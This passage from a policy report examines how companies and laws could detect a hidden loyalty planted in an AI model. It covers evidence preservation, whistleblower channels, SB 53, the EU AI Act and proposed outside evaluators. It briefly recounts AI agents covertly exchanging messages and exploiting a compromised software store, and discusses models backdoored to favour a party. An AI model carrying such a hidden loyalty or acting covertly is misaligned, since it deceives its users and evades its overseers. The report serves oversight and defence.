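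Employees need a way to report that does not go through the person they suspect, as Frutiger's experience at Crypto AG shows. They also need protection from retaliation and a clear rule about whom to tell. When the team at OpenAI saw the agents' messages in May, its observation did not reach the people who needed it. There is no public sign that anyone silenced the team, so a clear rule might have helped more than legal protection.

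### Preserving evidence before removing anything

OpenAI preserved evidence better than Vodafone, which lost server logs and visitor books after the Athens discovery. When OpenAI's responders took the compromised software store offline on 5 July, they preserved its storage, and the company later quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. But preserved evidence helps only if someone examines it before the system goes back into use, and tests resumed on 7 July, before the leaders in charge understood how the agents had been using the store.

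An AI company that finds signs of a hidden loyalty should first save exact copies of the weights, training data, system prompts and records of who changed them. It could then withdraw the model and keep studying the copy. That choice is easier than the one in Athens, where the police needed the taps to keep running. Withdrawing the model would still warn whoever planted the loyalty, so the company should decide beforehand who may delay the withdrawal, and for how long, while users continue to rely on the model. Anyone under suspicion should have no part in that decision and no access to the copies.

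### Laws and proposals in late 2026

| Measure | Status | Main provisions | Could it reach a hidden loyalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The largest developers must publish their safety practices, report critical incidents within 15 days and give certain employees an anonymous channel | Only if the loyalty threatened a catastrophe, or the developer broke its own published rules |
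| EU AI Act | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them and fine developers | Yes, if the Commission had a reason to look |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Only if the companies chose to look for one |
| Amodei's November proposal | Not law | Risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies | Most likely through the evaluators |

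The part of SB 53 most relevant to hidden loyalties requires the largest developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders. Its other duties are narrower, because an unauthorised change to the weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury, and a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that favoured one road builder would fall well short of that threshold.

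SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They might not cover an engineer who came across a hidden loyalty during other work, as Caflisch did with the weak ciphers at Crypto AG, although California's general whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct. Another provision of SB 53, which would have suited Frutiger's case, requires the largest developers to regularly pass anonymous reports to their directors and senior officers, but not to anyone the report accuses.

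The European Commission can evaluate a model even if nobody has been hurt. It can do so to investigate large-scale risks, or when a developer's documents do not show whether the developer is following the rules, and it can appoint independent experts to help. Developers must also document their training data and methods. However, the Commission's experts would face the same difficulty as the auditors of test models unless they learned from a tip-off or an anomaly whom the model might be serving.

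OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. These measures would help against a dishonest employee, but would do much less if the board itself wanted the AI system to have a hidden loyalty.

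In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposes turning some of these voluntary measures into law. According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), government agencies or licensed organisations would test leading models, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The tests would concentrate on biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security, so they could easily miss a loyalty that only affected which firm won a contract. Evaluators with "roughly employee-like access" would have a better chance of finding it, because they could read the training records and ask who had approved what.

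In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. In his second essay, Amodei later accepted part of this, saying that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority, but a Columbia University professor told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation. For now, outside evaluators work inside American AI companies only by agreement, and METR's investigation at Anthropic can continue past its eight weeks only if both sides consent.
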